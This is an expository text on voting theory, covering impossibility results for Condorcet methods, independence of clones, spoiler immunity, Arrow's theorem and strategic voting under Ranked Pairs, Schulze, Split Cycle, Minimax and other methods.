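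3. The 7 daceb voters leave. If d won now, the return of these seven, who all rank d first, could not make d lose. But with them present, a won alone, so d does not win. The only other defensible candidate is b, so b wins alone.
4. The 23 bdeac voters arrive. By positive involvement, b is still a winner, and a second tie-breaking voter, if needed, makes b the only one.
5. The 7 dbace voters leave. As in step 3, d cannot win without them, because d did not win with them. But d is now the only defensible candidate, so nobody can win.

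A method has to elect somebody, so no such method exists. Steps 3 and 5 still hold with the tie-breaking voters included, because each voter changes a margin by at most 1. The gaps between margins are at least 4 in the third election and at least 6 in the fifth, so the same candidates remain defensible.

The proof uses resolvability at only two points but would fail without it. Positive involvement alone guarantees only that a is *among* the winners of the second election. If d could tie with a there, d could also win the third election, and step 3 would not hold.

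### How each method escapes the contradiction

The same five elections show what different methods give up.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, leximax | d | d | d | d | d | The Condorcet loser wins the first election |
| Smith-Minimax | a | d | d | d | d | The 26 adbec voters make a lose |
| Schulze | a | a | b | d | d | The 23 bdeac voters make b lose |
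| Ranked Pairs, River, Stable Voting | a | a | b | b | d | If the 7 dbace voters return, they make d lose |
| Split Cycle | a | a | b | b and d | d | One voter cannot break the fourth election's tie |
| Borda | a | a | a | b | b | A Condorcet winner can lose |

Smith-Minimax is the obvious fix for Minimax. In the first election, d is outside the Smith set, so the method elects a. The 26 newcomers rank a first and d second, and their ballots let d beat b and e. This brings d into the Smith set, where it has by far the smallest worst loss, so the newcomers' ballots change the winner from a to d.

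The five elections alone don't show the problem with Borda. Borda elects a in the third, although b beats a by 62 and b's worst loss is 58. If 59 more voters ranked a first and b second, b would be the Condorcet winner, but Borda would still elect a. Black's method picks the same winners as Borda in the five elections, but adding the 59 voters would make it switch from a to b, which violates positive involvement.

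### Variations that do not help

The theorem still holds if, instead of requiring that one voter can always break a tie, we require only that some group of at most n voters can, for any fixed n. To prove this, we copy every ballot n times, which multiplies all the margins by n, and then apply the same five steps.

Allowing ties only when two margins are equal does not help either. No two margins are equal in the second and fourth elections, so such a method would elect a single candidate in each without tie-breaking voters, and the proof would be even shorter.

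The same result holds if negative involvement replaces positive involvement. Wherever the original proof adds ballots, the new one removes the reverse ballots, which has the same effect on the margins. Holliday first adds 147 copies of each of the 120 possible rankings so that there are always enough ballots to remove, although a smaller version needs only 477 voters.

The impossibility still holds if independence of clones replaces the Condorcet loser criterion. Under independence of clones, adding a near-identical candidate, whom all voters rank next to the original, does not change whether other candidates win. Holliday's proof uses an election with 209 voters who all rank d either first or last, so a, b, c and e are clones of one another. If b withdraws, a beats every other candidate and d loses. Bringing b back therefore cannot make d win. With b in the race, a and d are the only defensible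 candidates, so a wins, and the proof continues as before.

Methods that draw lots cannot meet both criteria and reward first-place support either. Suppose a method gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1 and a Condorcet loser a probability of 0, and that adding voters who rank a candidate alone in first place never lowers that candidate's chance. Then a is certain to win the first election, and remains certain to win when the 26 newcomers vote. If d had any chance in the third election, d would still have a chance in the second, after the d voters return, but a is certain to win the second. So d has no chance in the third election, and b is certain to win the third and fourth. By the same reasoning, d has no chance in the fifth, but nobody else can have a chance there either, which is a contradiction. This version of the proof needs no assumption about ties.

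Maximal lotteries, which meet both Condorcet criteria, must therefore sometimes lower a candidate's chance of winning when a new voter ranks that candidate first. If a beats b by 5 votes, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 5, candidate a has a 3 in 13 chance of winning. Adding a voter who ranks a first, c second and b third reduces it to 1 in 6, because a's chance rises with b's margin over c, which this ballot shrinks.

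### What remains open for four candidates

Holliday had proved a narrower theorem in 2024, for four candidates and with one further condition, *ordinal margin invariance*, which requires that the winners depend only on who beats whom and on the order of the margins by size. Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle and Stable Voting all satisfy it. Borda, Black and Kemeny do not, because they add margins.

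The condition makes ties easier to rule out. Suppose a method returns a tie when no two margins are equal. Counting every ballot three times keeps the margins in the same order, so the tie remains, but the gaps become too wide for one voter to change the order. That voter cannot break the tie, which violates resolvability. A method that satisfies both the condition and resolvability must therefore elect exactly one candidate whenever the margins all differ.

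The rest of the 2024 proof considers an election in which only a and d are defensible. If the method elects d, adding d voters produces an election that d must win. But adding b voters to a different election, in which only b and the Condorcet loser are defensible, produces that same election, so b must win it too. If the method elects a, adding a voters produces an election that a must win. But adding d voters to an election in which only d is defensible produces that same election, so d must win it too.

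This left open the possibility of a method that used the sizes of the margins or other information on the ballots. The 2026 theorem rules out any such method that has to handle five candidates. Holliday leaves open whether one could exist for elections with only four candidates, which has some practical interest because Alaska's general elections have four. With three or fewer candidates, Minimax satisfies all four conditions.

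### Voters who put two candidates first

Positive involvement protects only a candidate whom the new voter ranks *alone* in first place. Extending it to joint favorites makes it incompatible with the Condorcet winner criterion even without the other two conditions, as Pérez also showed. Suppose three voters cast the ballots abc, bca and cab, and a wins, alone or in a tie. Two more voters then arrive who rank a and c equally first and b last. Their ballots make c the Condorcet winner, so a loses despite gaining two joint first places. By symmetry, the same problem arises if b or c wins the original election.

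The two new voters are no worse off, because they like c as much as a. A fairer requirement is that if one of a voter's joint favorites would win without that voter's ballot, one of them should still win with it. With three candidates, minimax meets this requirement if it breaks ties by a fixed order. With four or more, no Condorcet method that always elects one candidate can meet it, and 37 or fewer voters are enough to produce the conflict.

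The proof uses the defensible set again. Suppose that b beats c by 12, d beats b by 10, a beats d by 8, b and c each beat a by 6, and c and d draw. Candidate b is not defensible, because it loses to d by 10 and d's worst loss is only 8. Candidate d is not defensible either, because it loses to a by 8 and a's worst loss is only 6. The winner is therefore a or c. Eight more voters then join, ranking a and c joint first, then b, then d. One of their favorites must still win. But c still beats a by 6, and c's worst loss is now only 4, so a is no longer defensible. Candidate b now beats c by only 4, but b's worst loss has fallen to 2, so c is not defensible either.

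The corresponding requirement for joint last places fails with 34 voters. These results matter when voters leave several candidates unranked, and so tied for last.

### Giving up the Condorcet winner criterion

The Borda count satisfies the other three conditions, as well as participation and reinforcement. A supporter can argue that a ballot should always help the voter's favorite, and that this matters more than one narrow head-to-head loss.

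Instant runoff also satisfies positive involvement and the Condorcet loser criterion. A ballot that ranks x first counts for x as long as x remains, so it cannot keep any of x's rivals in the race. By turning out in Alaska's 2022 special election, Palin's voters harmed their second choice, Begich, but they could not have harmed Palin.

As with participation, the price is that a Condorcet winner can lose in an ordinary election without any cycle, as Begich did.

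### Giving up the Condorcet loser criterion

Minimax has the strongest theoretical case of the four alternatives. Holliday and Pacuit start from May's theorem, a result of 1952 that derives majority voting between two candidates from a few simple conditions. They extend it to three candidates. Besides treating all voters and all candidates alike, the method must satisfy the winner criterion and positive involvement, and it must meet three further conditions:

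- If one voter moves a winner from last place to first, that candidate becomes the only winner.
- Counting every ballot twice does not make a winner lose.
- Adding one ballot of each possible ranking does not make a winner lose.

Any method that meets all of these conditions must choose from the Minimax winners. The result also holds if a weaker condition about spoiler candidates replaces the Condorcet winner criterion.

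Positive involvement helps rule out candidates that are not defensible. Suppose a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 5. Candidate a is not defensible, because c beats a by 5 and c's worst loss is 3. Candidate c is not defensible either, because b beats c by 3 and b's worst loss is 1. That leaves b, the Minimax winner. If instead b beats c by 5 and c beats a by 3, both a and b are defensible, and the other conditions are needed to rule out a.

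Minimax satisfies all of these conditions with more than three candidates, and Holliday and Pacuit know of no other method that does. Whether it is the only one is an open question. They do show that any method satisfying slightly stronger versions of the conditions, including ordinal margin invariance, must sometimes elect a Condorcet loser when there are four candidates. Supporters of Minimax can therefore defend its violation of the loser criterion as a consequence of conditions that are each hard to reject, while opponents can conclude from the same result that one of the conditions is too strong.

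Minimax needs two refinements to do what its supporters promise, one of which concerns ties. Suppose b beats c, c beats d, d beats b and b beats a, each by 5, while a beats c and d by 1. All four candidates have a worst loss of 5. One more voter who ranks only a can make a the sole winner, but one who must rank everyone cannot, because any order of b, c and d also reduces the worst loss of at least one of them.

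*Leximax* removes this difficulty. It compares the candidates' worst margins, then the second-worst margins of those still tied, and so on. Here it elects b, whose other two margins are both wins by 5. Holliday notes that it satisfies the winner criterion, positive involvement and resolvability, even when voters must rank everyone. Brandt and colleagues, who call it leximin, show that for three candidates it is the only margin-based method that treats the candidates alike, elects only Minimax winners, and always makes a tied winner the sole winner when that candidate moves up on a single ballot.

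The other refinement concerns how to measure a loss. Holliday and Pacuit show that Minimax violates positive involvement if it counts only the votes on the winning side. Suppose that 6 voters rank only a, 2 rank the candidates cab and 6 rank them bca. Then a beats b by 8 to 6, b beats c by 6 to 2 and c beats a by 8 to 6. Counting winning votes, c has the smallest loss, with 6 votes against it compared with 8 for a and b, so c wins. If three more voters rank the candidates cba, b beats a by 9 to 8 and c by 6 to 5, so b wins and c loses, even though the new voters rank c first. If losses were measured by margins, c would not have won before the new voters joined, because its loss by 4 votes was the largest.

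### Giving up positive involvement

Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Stable Voting satisfy both Condorcet criteria and resolvability. They suit an organization that must fill one post and whose members would not accept a Condorcet loser or a tie that is hard to break.

Supporters of these methods can argue that a first-place vote is only part of a ballot. In the fifth election of Holliday's proof, Ranked Pairs elects d, but it elects b if 7 voters with the ranking dbace join. These voters prefer d to b, but their ballots also affect the other contests. Candidate d's win depends on e's victory over b. Because the new voters rank both b and a over e, they cut that victory from 42 to 35 and increase a's victory over e from 36 to 43. Ranked Pairs then keeps a's victory over e and skips e's victory over b, so nothing prevents it from keeping b's victory over d.

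The same seven voters would not have hurt d if they had ranked only d. A ballot that ranks one candidate and ties the rest improves that candidate's margin against every other candidate and leaves all other margins unchanged. Under Ranked Pairs and Schulze, such a ballot can therefore never cause that candidate to lose, for the same reason that these methods are monotonic. This is only a limited remedy, because it requires some voters to withhold rankings that the method is meant to collect.

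Supporters can also say that the failures are rare. In *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) reply that the overall rate is the wrong measure. Two Condorcet methods usually elect the same candidate, and the choice between them matters only when they don't, so the rate should be measured in those elections. It should also be compared with how often one voter can make any candidate lose. Measured this way, they argue, much of a voter's influence under some methods works against the voter's own favorite.

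### Giving up resolvability

Split Cycle satisfies the other three conditions, at the price of some ties that one voter cannot break.

Four-candidate elections with no drawn contests and no equal margins fall into 1,920 types. Two elections are of the same type if, apart from the candidates' names, they agree on who beats whom and on the order of the margins. Holliday found that Split Cycle returns two winners in 104 of these types, or 5.4 percent, and never more than two. Copeland's method ties in 960, and the method that elects every defensible candidate ties in 598. In the simulations with very large electorates, Split Cycle ties only about 1 percent of the time, because random ballots do not produce all the types equally often.

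Its supporters can argue that the tie accurately reflects the votes. In the fourth election of the proof, b loses to e by 35 votes but has a chain of wins of strength 43 back to e, and d loses to a and b but has a chain of strength 35 back to them. Schulze rejects b and Ranked Pairs rejects d, and either choice lets a group of new voters hurt the candidate they rank first.

But filling a single office requires breaking ties, and the theorem also applies to Split Cycle combined with its tie-breaker. If the tie-breaker is a head-to-head comparison on the same ballots, b beats d by 5 votes in the fourth election. Candidate d won the fifth election, which differs only in lacking the 7 dbace voters, so by voting they have again made their favorite lose. If the tie-breaker is a fair lottery, those 7 voters reduce d's chance of winning from 100% to 50%.

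Split Cycle's guarantee therefore covers only a place among the finalists. This is still useful if the organization can hold a separate runoff, in which the finalists campaign and the members vote again. For an election that must produce a winner from a single set of ballots, the practical choice is among the other three methods.

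## Candidates who enter, leave or resemble one another

An election result can change when a party nominates a rival candidate or a candidate withdraws late, as well as when ballots are added. Ideally, a losing candidate could join or leave the race without changing the winner. No method that settles two-candidate elections by majority vote can guarantee this. Weaker guarantees are possible, and the methods that meet both Condorcet criteria differ widely in which ones they provide.

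### Why full independence is impossible

The full guarantee is *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), under which the choice between x and y depends only on how voters rank x against y. In Javidian and colleagues' version for methods that pick winners, if x wins and y does not, y must not win after any changes that keep x and y in the same order on every ballot.

Three ballots, abc, bca and cab, are enough to prove that no Condorcet method meets this condition:

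1. Suppose all three voters move b to the bottom. The ballots become acb, cab and cab, so c beats a by 2 to 1 and b by 3 to 0, and must win alone.
2. Nobody has changed the order of a and c, so IIA implies that a could not have won the original election.
3. Moving c to the bottom rules out b in the same way, because a beats b. Moving a to the bottom rules out c, because b beats c.
4. That leaves nobody to elect.

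Withdrawals have the same effect. Whoever wins the three-way race loses head-to-head to one of the other two, and that rival wins if the third candidate leaves. If a lottery picks a, for example, and b then withdraws, c wins. This version of the argument assumes only that the method follows majority rule when there are two candidates, so plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff fail too.

### Arrow's theorem

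The economist Kenneth Arrow made IIA famous in 1951 with a theorem about methods that turn the ballots into a ranking of all the candidates, possibly with ties. Suppose there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, and the method gives a ranking for every possible profile. Suppose also that it meets two conditions:

- If every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
- The order of x and y in the result depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.

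Then one voter is a dictator, meaning that whenever this voter ranks x above y, the result does too, regardless of the other ballots.

The theorem shows only that these conditions cannot all hold without a dictator, though people often cite it as proof that no voting method is fair. Holliday concludes that IIA is probably too strong, and points out that no ranked method in practical use satisfies it.

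Nick Baigent proposed a weaker version in 1987. If no voter changes how they rank x against y between two elections, the method may place x ahead of y in one and neither ahead in the other, but it may not reverse them. Schulze's method violates even this version. In the variant of the four-candidate cycle in which d beats b by one vote, the method places b ahead of d. If every voter moved a and c to the bottom, d would still beat b by one vote, but the method would place d ahead.

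Split Cycle satisfies the weaker version, although Baigent proved a theorem like Arrow's for that version. With four or more candidates, any method that ranks everyone and satisfies the weaker version gives some voter a veto: the result never places y above x when this voter prefers x. *Split Cycle* explains that the method avoids this because the victories it keeps need not form a ranking. In the original four-candidate cycle, it keeps d's victory over a and a's over c, but d did not beat c. Choosing a winner requires only that the kept victories contain no cycle.

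### Near-identical candidates

Vote splitting is the most familiar way a losing candidate changes a result. In Borda's 21-voter election, for example, every voter ranks b and c next to each other. Plurality elects a, but if b withdraws, c beats a by 13 to 8.

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman defined a set of *clones* as two or more candidates, but not all of them, with no outsider between any two of them on any ballot. A method is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes which outsiders win or whether at least one clone wins. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), Tideman found that instant runoff was the only well-known method of the time that passed. Instant runoff is neither a Condorcet method nor monotonic, so Tideman devised Ranked Pairs.

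Clones can also help each other. In the 11-voter election from earlier sections, 2 voters rank the candidates abc, 4 rank them bca and 5 rank them cab. Suppose b's party nominates a second candidate, b′, and every voter ranks b′ directly below b.

| | Wins before | Wins after | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| **b** | 1 | 2 | 10 | 21 |
| **b′** | – | 1 | – | 10 |
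| **c** | 1 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Copeland's method goes from a three-way tie to a tie between a and b. Holliday's rule (most wins, then smallest loss) switches from c to b. Only a and b now have two wins, and b lost to a by 3 while a lost to c by 7. Black's method also switches from c to b, because b now has the most Borda points, and Nanson's method makes the same switch. Under these last three methods, b's party wins the office by nominating a second candidate whom all 11 voters like less than b.

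Under other methods, having a clone can hurt a candidate. With 4 abc, 5 bca and 8 cab ballots, Baldwin's method elects c, but if a clone of c joins directly below c on every ballot, it elects b. Kemeny's method elects c with the 11 ballots, because the best ranking, cab, reverses only b's one-vote win over c. If c's party nominates four candidates instead, ranking them all above b reverses four one-vote wins, so the best ranking puts b on top and reverses a's 3-vote win over b.

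Clones can change the outcome under Minimax when they beat one another in a cycle. In the 15-voter election, a, b and c are clones because every voter ranks d first or last. Minimax elects d, but if b withdraws, c beats both remaining candidates and wins. Smith-Minimax avoids this by removing d first, but it fails when the clones are part of a larger cycle. If we triple the 11 ballots and replace c with three clones who beat one another in a cycle by 22 to 11, each clone loses to another by 11 votes. The worst loss for b is by 9, so b wins instead of a clone.

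Split Cycle, Schulze, Ranked Pairs and River avoid these problems because they rely on chains of victories. An outsider has the same margin against every clone, so shortening a chain that passes through several clones to pass through only one doesn't weaken it. Smith-IRV and the Woodall, Benham and Tideman hybrids are also independent of clones, apart from ties in first places, because an eliminated clone's votes go to another clone. Condorcet-IRV is not independent of clones. In the 21-voter election it elects c, the Condorcet winner, but if three clones who beat one another in a cycle replace c, there is no Condorcet winner, so instant runoff decides the election and elects b.

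Ranked Pairs can lose its independence of clones when there are ties. Tideman proved the property for elections in which no contest is drawn and margins are equal only because of clones. In 1989 Thomas Zavist and Tideman showed that it can fail in other elections, and proposed ordering equal victories by one voter's ballot, which restores it. To avoid favoring one voter, Tideman later suggested using each voter's ballot in turn as the tiebreaker and electing every candidate who wins at least once, which can produce ties.

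Independence of clones does not ensure that the right clone wins. Under instant runoff, a clone with more first places can outlast another whom most voters prefer to it. *Composition consistency* also requires the method to choose among the clones as it would if they were the only candidates. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) shows that most of the methods it examines (instant runoff, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle) fail this requirement, although one variant of Ranked Pairs meets it. The paper also gives an efficient way to modify any method that treats the candidates alike so that it meets the requirement and keeps its other desirable properties.

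Perfect clones are rare in large elections, because a single voter who ranks another candidate between two candidates stops them from being perfect clones, and the guarantee then no longer applies. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) therefore considers candidates who are nearly clones.

### Candidates outside the Smith set

Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives requires that removing any candidate outside the Smith set leave the winners unchanged. It covers the many candidates who have no chance of winning and lose to every serious contender.

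The Benham and Woodall methods always elect from the Smith set, but removing a candidate outside that set can change the winner. In Green-Armytage's example, 6 voters rank dabc, 5 rank bcad and 4 rank cabd. Both methods elect b, but they elect a if d, who loses to every other candidate head to head, withdraws. Smith-IRV and Tideman's alternative method elect a with or without d.

The chain-based methods pass because no chain leads from a candidate outside the Smith set back into it, so outsiders cannot be part of a chain that offsets one member's loss to another. Copeland's method and Holliday's rule pass because each outsider gives every member exactly one more win. The methods of Black, Nanson and Baldwin fail because a member's margins over outsiders count toward its Borda score. If a fourth candidate joins the 11-voter cycle and loses to a and c by 1 vote and to b by 5, Nanson's method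 elects b instead of c.

### Candidates whom everyone ranks below another

Independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives requires that if every voter ranks y above x, removing x does not change the winners. Suppose a committee is choosing between several plans, and somebody proposes one of them again at a higher price. Everyone prefers the original, so adding the new plan should make no difference. Döring and colleagues stress how easy it would be to manipulate a method that violates this criterion, since anybody can copy an existing proposal and make it worse in every respect.

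In the following election, all 13 voters rank b above a.

| Voters | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | badc | bdca | dcba | cbad |

Without a, b beats d by 9, d beats c by 3 and c beats b by 1, so b has the smallest loss and wins under all the chain-based methods. With a in the race, c beats a by 5 and a beats d by 5, which gives c a chain to d of strength 5, stronger than its loss to d. Split Cycle then returns a tie between b and c. Ranked Pairs keeps the victories of b over a, b over d, c over a and a over d, skips d's victory over c, keeps c's victory over b, and elects c.

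River still elects b because of its extra condition. It keeps b's victory over a first, because that victory is unanimous. For any other candidate z, b does at least as well against z as a does, so River considers b's victory over z before a's. If River keeps b's victory, or skips it because z already has a loss, then z has a loss when River reaches a's victory, so River skips a's. If River skips b's victory because a chain of kept victories runs from z to b, that chain continues to a, so a's victory would also complete a cycle and River skips it. Candidate a therefore has no kept victories, and removing a does not change the winner.

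When margins are equal, this works only if River considers b's victory over z before a's. A committee can ensure this by ordering equal victories according to one voter's ballot, since every voter ranks b above a. If it instead uses a list of candidates fixed in advance, the list could put a first, and the guarantee could fail.

In a public election with thousands of ballots, voters almost never unanimously prefer one candidate to another. Döring and colleagues therefore extend River's guarantee to cases without unanimity. The guarantee holds if y does at least as well as x against every other candidate, and y's margin over x is at least as large as the margin, for or against x, in any of x's other contests.

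Döring and colleagues also have five-candidate examples in which Schulze and Stable Voting fail the unanimous version. Smith-Minimax fails it dramatically. Take the 15-voter election in which d is the Condorcet loser and add x, whom all voters rank below a:

| Voters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | daxbc | dbcax | dcaxb | axbcd | bcadx | caxbd |

Candidate d beats x by 9 to 6, and x beats b by 10 to 5, so adding x puts d in the Smith set. Because d also has the smallest worst loss, Smith-Minimax now elects d, who lost to every other candidate before x joined. Minimax elects d with or without x. It always passes this test because y beats every other candidate by at least as much as x does, so removing x doesn't change any remaining candidate's worst loss.

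### Spoilers

Independence of clones does not cover every candidate whom voters would call a spoiler. *Split Cycle* gives the 2000 election in Florida as an example. Gore and Nader would have been clones only if no voter had ranked Bush between them, and some voters surely would have ranked him there. Burlington's 2009 election had no clones either, but the Condorcet winner lost because a third candidate ran, even though the method used, instant runoff, is independent of clones.

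Holliday and Pacuit therefore propose *immunity to spoilers*. If candidate *a* would win without candidate *b*, and *a* beats *b* head-to-head, then *b*'s entry must not make both of them lose. This covers Gore and Nader no matter where voters rank Bush, as long as more voters prefer Gore to Nader than Nader to Gore.

Copeland's method, Holliday's rule and Minimax pass. If a has the most wins, or the smallest worst loss, then the entry of someone a beats cannot lift a third candidate past a. Several methods that use chains fail:

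| | over a | over b | over c | over d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | −3 | 7 | 1 |
| **b** | 3 | – | −5 | 9 |
| **c** | −7 | 5 | – | −11 |
| **d** | −1 | −9 | 11 | – |

Without d, a beats c by 7, c beats b by 5 and b beats a by 3, so a wins. Candidate d loses to a, loses to b by 9 and beats c by 11. Adding d therefore gives b a chain of wins of strength 9 through d to c, which outweighs b's 5-vote loss to c. Ranked Pairs, River and Stable Voting then elect b, so d has spoiled the election for a. Split Cycle returns a tie between a and b.

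Schulze still elects a here, but it can fail with five candidates. Suppose c beats a by 11, b beats c by 9, a beats b by 7, and each of the three beats d by 1. Schulze elects b. Then e enters, who loses to b and c by 1 and to d by 11 but beats a by 9. The chain from d through e and a to b has strength 7, and no chain to d is stronger than 1. Schulze now elects d, who was the Condorcet loser before e entered. Split Cycle elects both b and d. Its guarantee keeps b among the winners but does not prevent e's entry from making d a winner too.

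### When a losing candidate should matter

Holliday and Pacuit think a losing candidate should sometimes affect the result. Suppose a beats c by 1, b beats a by 3 and c beats b by 5. If b were not running, a would win. With b in the race, they agree with supporters of Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze that c should win, because c has the smallest loss. Although b loses, a majority preferred b to a, which is a legitimate reason to reconsider a. Immunity to spoilers therefore applies only when a beats b. Holliday argues that no reasonable method could meet a version without this condition.

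A supporter of Ranked Pairs or River can extend the reply to the election in the last table. The supporter can argue that the contests against d are evidence about b and c as well as d, and that they weaken c's case against b. Since b beat a by 3, a should then no longer keep the office. Holliday and Pacuit answer that nothing new counts against a, because a's losses are the same as before and a new candidate can add cycles but cannot remove any. In their view, a cycle is a reason to discount a loss, never to take one more seriously.

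This argument supports a stronger condition, *stability for winners*. If a would win without b and beats b, then a must still win when b enters, though b may win too. But the condition can force ties. In the same election, a would win without d and beats d, while b would win without a and beats a, so both must win, even though an organization filling one post from one set of ballots can elect only one of them. Holliday and Pacuit prove that any method with this property that also elects the candidate with the smallest loss in three-candidate cycles must sometimes produce ties that one voter cannot break.

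Holliday and Pacuit also argue that when other methods are more decisive, it is mostly because they violate stability. They simulated elections with seven candidates and 9 to 1,001 voters, in which every ranking was equally likely, and examined those where Schulze excludes somebody whom Split Cycle would elect. In more than half of these, Schulze had excluded a candidate who beat some rival and would have won without that rival. For Ranked Pairs, with six or seven candidates and 55 or 101 voters, the share was about 85 percent. These are shares of the elections in which the methods disagree, not of all elections. Holliday and Pacuit still prefer a guarantee to evidence that failures are rare, since nobody knows how likely each set of ballots is in a real election.

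### Which methods have which protection

The table combines the findings of Döring and colleagues, Holliday, and Holliday and Pacuit with the examples above. It covers only margin-based methods.

| Method | Clones | Candidates outside the Smith set | Spoilers | Candidates all voters rank below another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | No |
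| Ranked Pairs | Yes, if only clones cause equal margins, or with a special tie-break | Yes | No | No |
| River | Yes, with a suitable tie-break | Yes | No | Yes, if the preferred candidate's victories come first in ties |
| Stable Voting | Yes, if only clones cause equal margins | Yes, if no margins are equal | No | No |
| Copeland; most wins, then smallest loss | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smith-Minimax, Kemeny | No | Yes | No | No |
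| Black, Nanson, Baldwin | No | No | No | No |
| Minimax (fails the loser criterion) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Which missing protection matters most depends on who can nominate candidates. If parties can nominate as many as they like, a method without protection against clones gives them a reason to nominate several similar ones. A "Final Four" election limits the damage, but a party could still try to get two similar candidates through the earlier round. In a committee where any member can propose a motion, River's protection against inferior copies matters more than it would in a city election.

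## Strategic voting and the use made of lower rankings

Voters can sometimes get a better result by submitting rankings they don't believe in, and no reasonable ranked method prevents this entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite did so independently in 1975. Suppose a method always elects one candidate without drawing lots, accepts any ranking, and can elect any of at least three candidates. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose favorite among those candidates always wins, or in some election a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

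The ballots abc, bca and cab are enough to prove that Condorcet methods are open to strategic voting. Whoever wins, one of the three voters ranks the winner last. If a wins, the bca voter can submit cba instead. Candidate c then has two of the three first places and must win, and the voter prefers c to a. If b or c wins, the voter who ranks the winner last can gain in the same way.

The theorem doesn't show how often voters can gain by ranking candidates insincerely, how many voters must do so together, or what happens if they misjudge the other ballots. Methods that meet both criteria differ a good deal on these points.

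### Ranking another candidate above the favorite

The bca voter's move is an example of *compromising*, which means raising an acceptable candidate, often above one's favorite, to stop a worse one from winning. Under every Condorcet method that elects a single winner from strict rankings, voters can sometimes gain by ranking another candidate above their favorite. The bca voter can rank b first in only two ways. The honest ballot elects a, and so does bac, which makes a the Condorcet winner. The voter can get a better result only by ranking c first.

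Instant runoff cannot guarantee it either. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, show that one of the three voters gains by copying another's ballot under any method that meets a very weak majority condition. The condition is that when the ballots contain only two different rankings, the method must elect the top choice of the more common one. The example proves less if ballots allow ties, because the bca voter could put b and c equal first, and c would then lose to nobody and win under Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze.

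Which voters can gain by compromising depends on the method. In the 11-voter cycle from earlier sections (2 abc, 4 bca and 5 cab ballots), Ranked Pairs and Schulze elect c, whom the two abc voters like least. If those two submit bac, b beats both a and c by 6 to 5 and wins. The Condorcet-IRV hybrids already elect b, so under them the five cab voters can gain by compromising. If they submit acb, a has 7 of the 11 first places and wins, and they prefer a to b.

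Compromising alone cannot defeat a Condorcet winner under a Condorcet method. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner, and some voters who prefer y raise y on their ballots. They already ranked y above x, so they change none of x's contests, and x still beats everyone. Under instant runoff, honest voters can have a reason to compromise. In Alaska's 2022 special election, Begich would have won if enough of the Palin voters who ranked him second had ranked him first.

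When a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, a large enough group can change the result of any Condorcet method by voting strategically. A majority prefers some rival to whichever candidate wins, and if all of those voters rank the rival first, the rival wins.

### Burying

*Burying* means ranking a strong rival insincerely low, usually below a candidate who seems to have no chance. It can create a cycle where the honest ballots have none. Suppose the honest preferences of 11 voters are as follows:

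| Voters | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | abc | bac | cba |

Candidate b beats a by 6 to 5 and c by 9 to 2, so b is the Condorcet winner. If the five abc voters submit acb instead, c beats b by 7 to 4, a beats c by 9 to 2, and b still beats a by 6 to 5. The smallest loss in this cycle is a's, so a wins under Ranked Pairs, Schulze and most other margin-based methods.

The hybrids still elect b. The five voters can rank b lower on their own ballots, but they can't reduce b's four first places. Candidate c, their decoy, has only two first places and is eliminated first, and b then beats a.

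Burying can still work against the hybrids. In a second election, 5 voters rank the candidates abc, 2 rank them bac and 4 rank them cba. Candidate b is again the Condorcet winner, but now has the fewest first places. If the five abc voters bury b by voting acb, the hybrids eliminate b, and a then beats c by 7 to 4. The table shows who wins each election with burying.

| Method | 5 abc, 4 bac, 2 cba | 5 abc, 2 bac, 4 cba |
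|---|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, Smith-Minimax, Kemeny, Nanson | a | a |
| Bottom-two-runoff IRV | a | a |
| Black | a | c |
| Baldwin | b | a |
| Condorcet-IRV and the other four hybrids | b | a |
| Copeland | a, b and c | a, b and c |

In the second election, instant runoff would have elected a from the honest ballots. With three candidates, burying under a hybrid can only elect somebody whom instant runoff would have elected from the honest ballots, because burying changes neither the first places nor the contest that follows when b is eliminated. A voter choosing between instant runoff and a hybrid therefore has little reason to worry about burying, but a voter choosing between a hybrid and Ranked Pairs does have reason to.

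Burying can also backfire. In the second election, burying under Black's method elects c, whom the five voters like least. In the first election, the four bac voters might expect the burying and bury a in return by submitting bca. Candidate c then beats a by 6 to 5 and b by 7 to 4, so every Condorcet method must elect c. Nine of the 11 voters honestly rank c last, and c is the Condorcet loser on the honest ballots, but both criteria apply only to the ballots cast.

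Nobody knows how often real voters would bury a rival. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that the usual methods for electing one person, such as plurality, runoffs and instant runoff, give voters no reason to do it, so there is little experience of its long-run effects.

### Later-no-harm and later-no-help

A voter may hesitate to rank a second choice at all, for fear that it will count against the first. Douglas Woodall, a mathematician who also devised one of the hybrids, turned this worry into two criteria in the 1990s:

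- **Later-no-harm.** Adding a lower choice to a ballot cannot make a candidate already ranked on it lose.
- **Later-no-help.** Adding a lower choice to a ballot cannot make a candidate already ranked on it win.

Instant runoff meets both, because a ballot's lower choices don't count until every candidate above them is out. In 1997 Woodall proved that later-no-harm is incompatible with the Condorcet winner criterion. A short version of the argument uses nine voters, six of whom rank only one candidate:

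| Voters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | abc | bca | cab | a | b | c |

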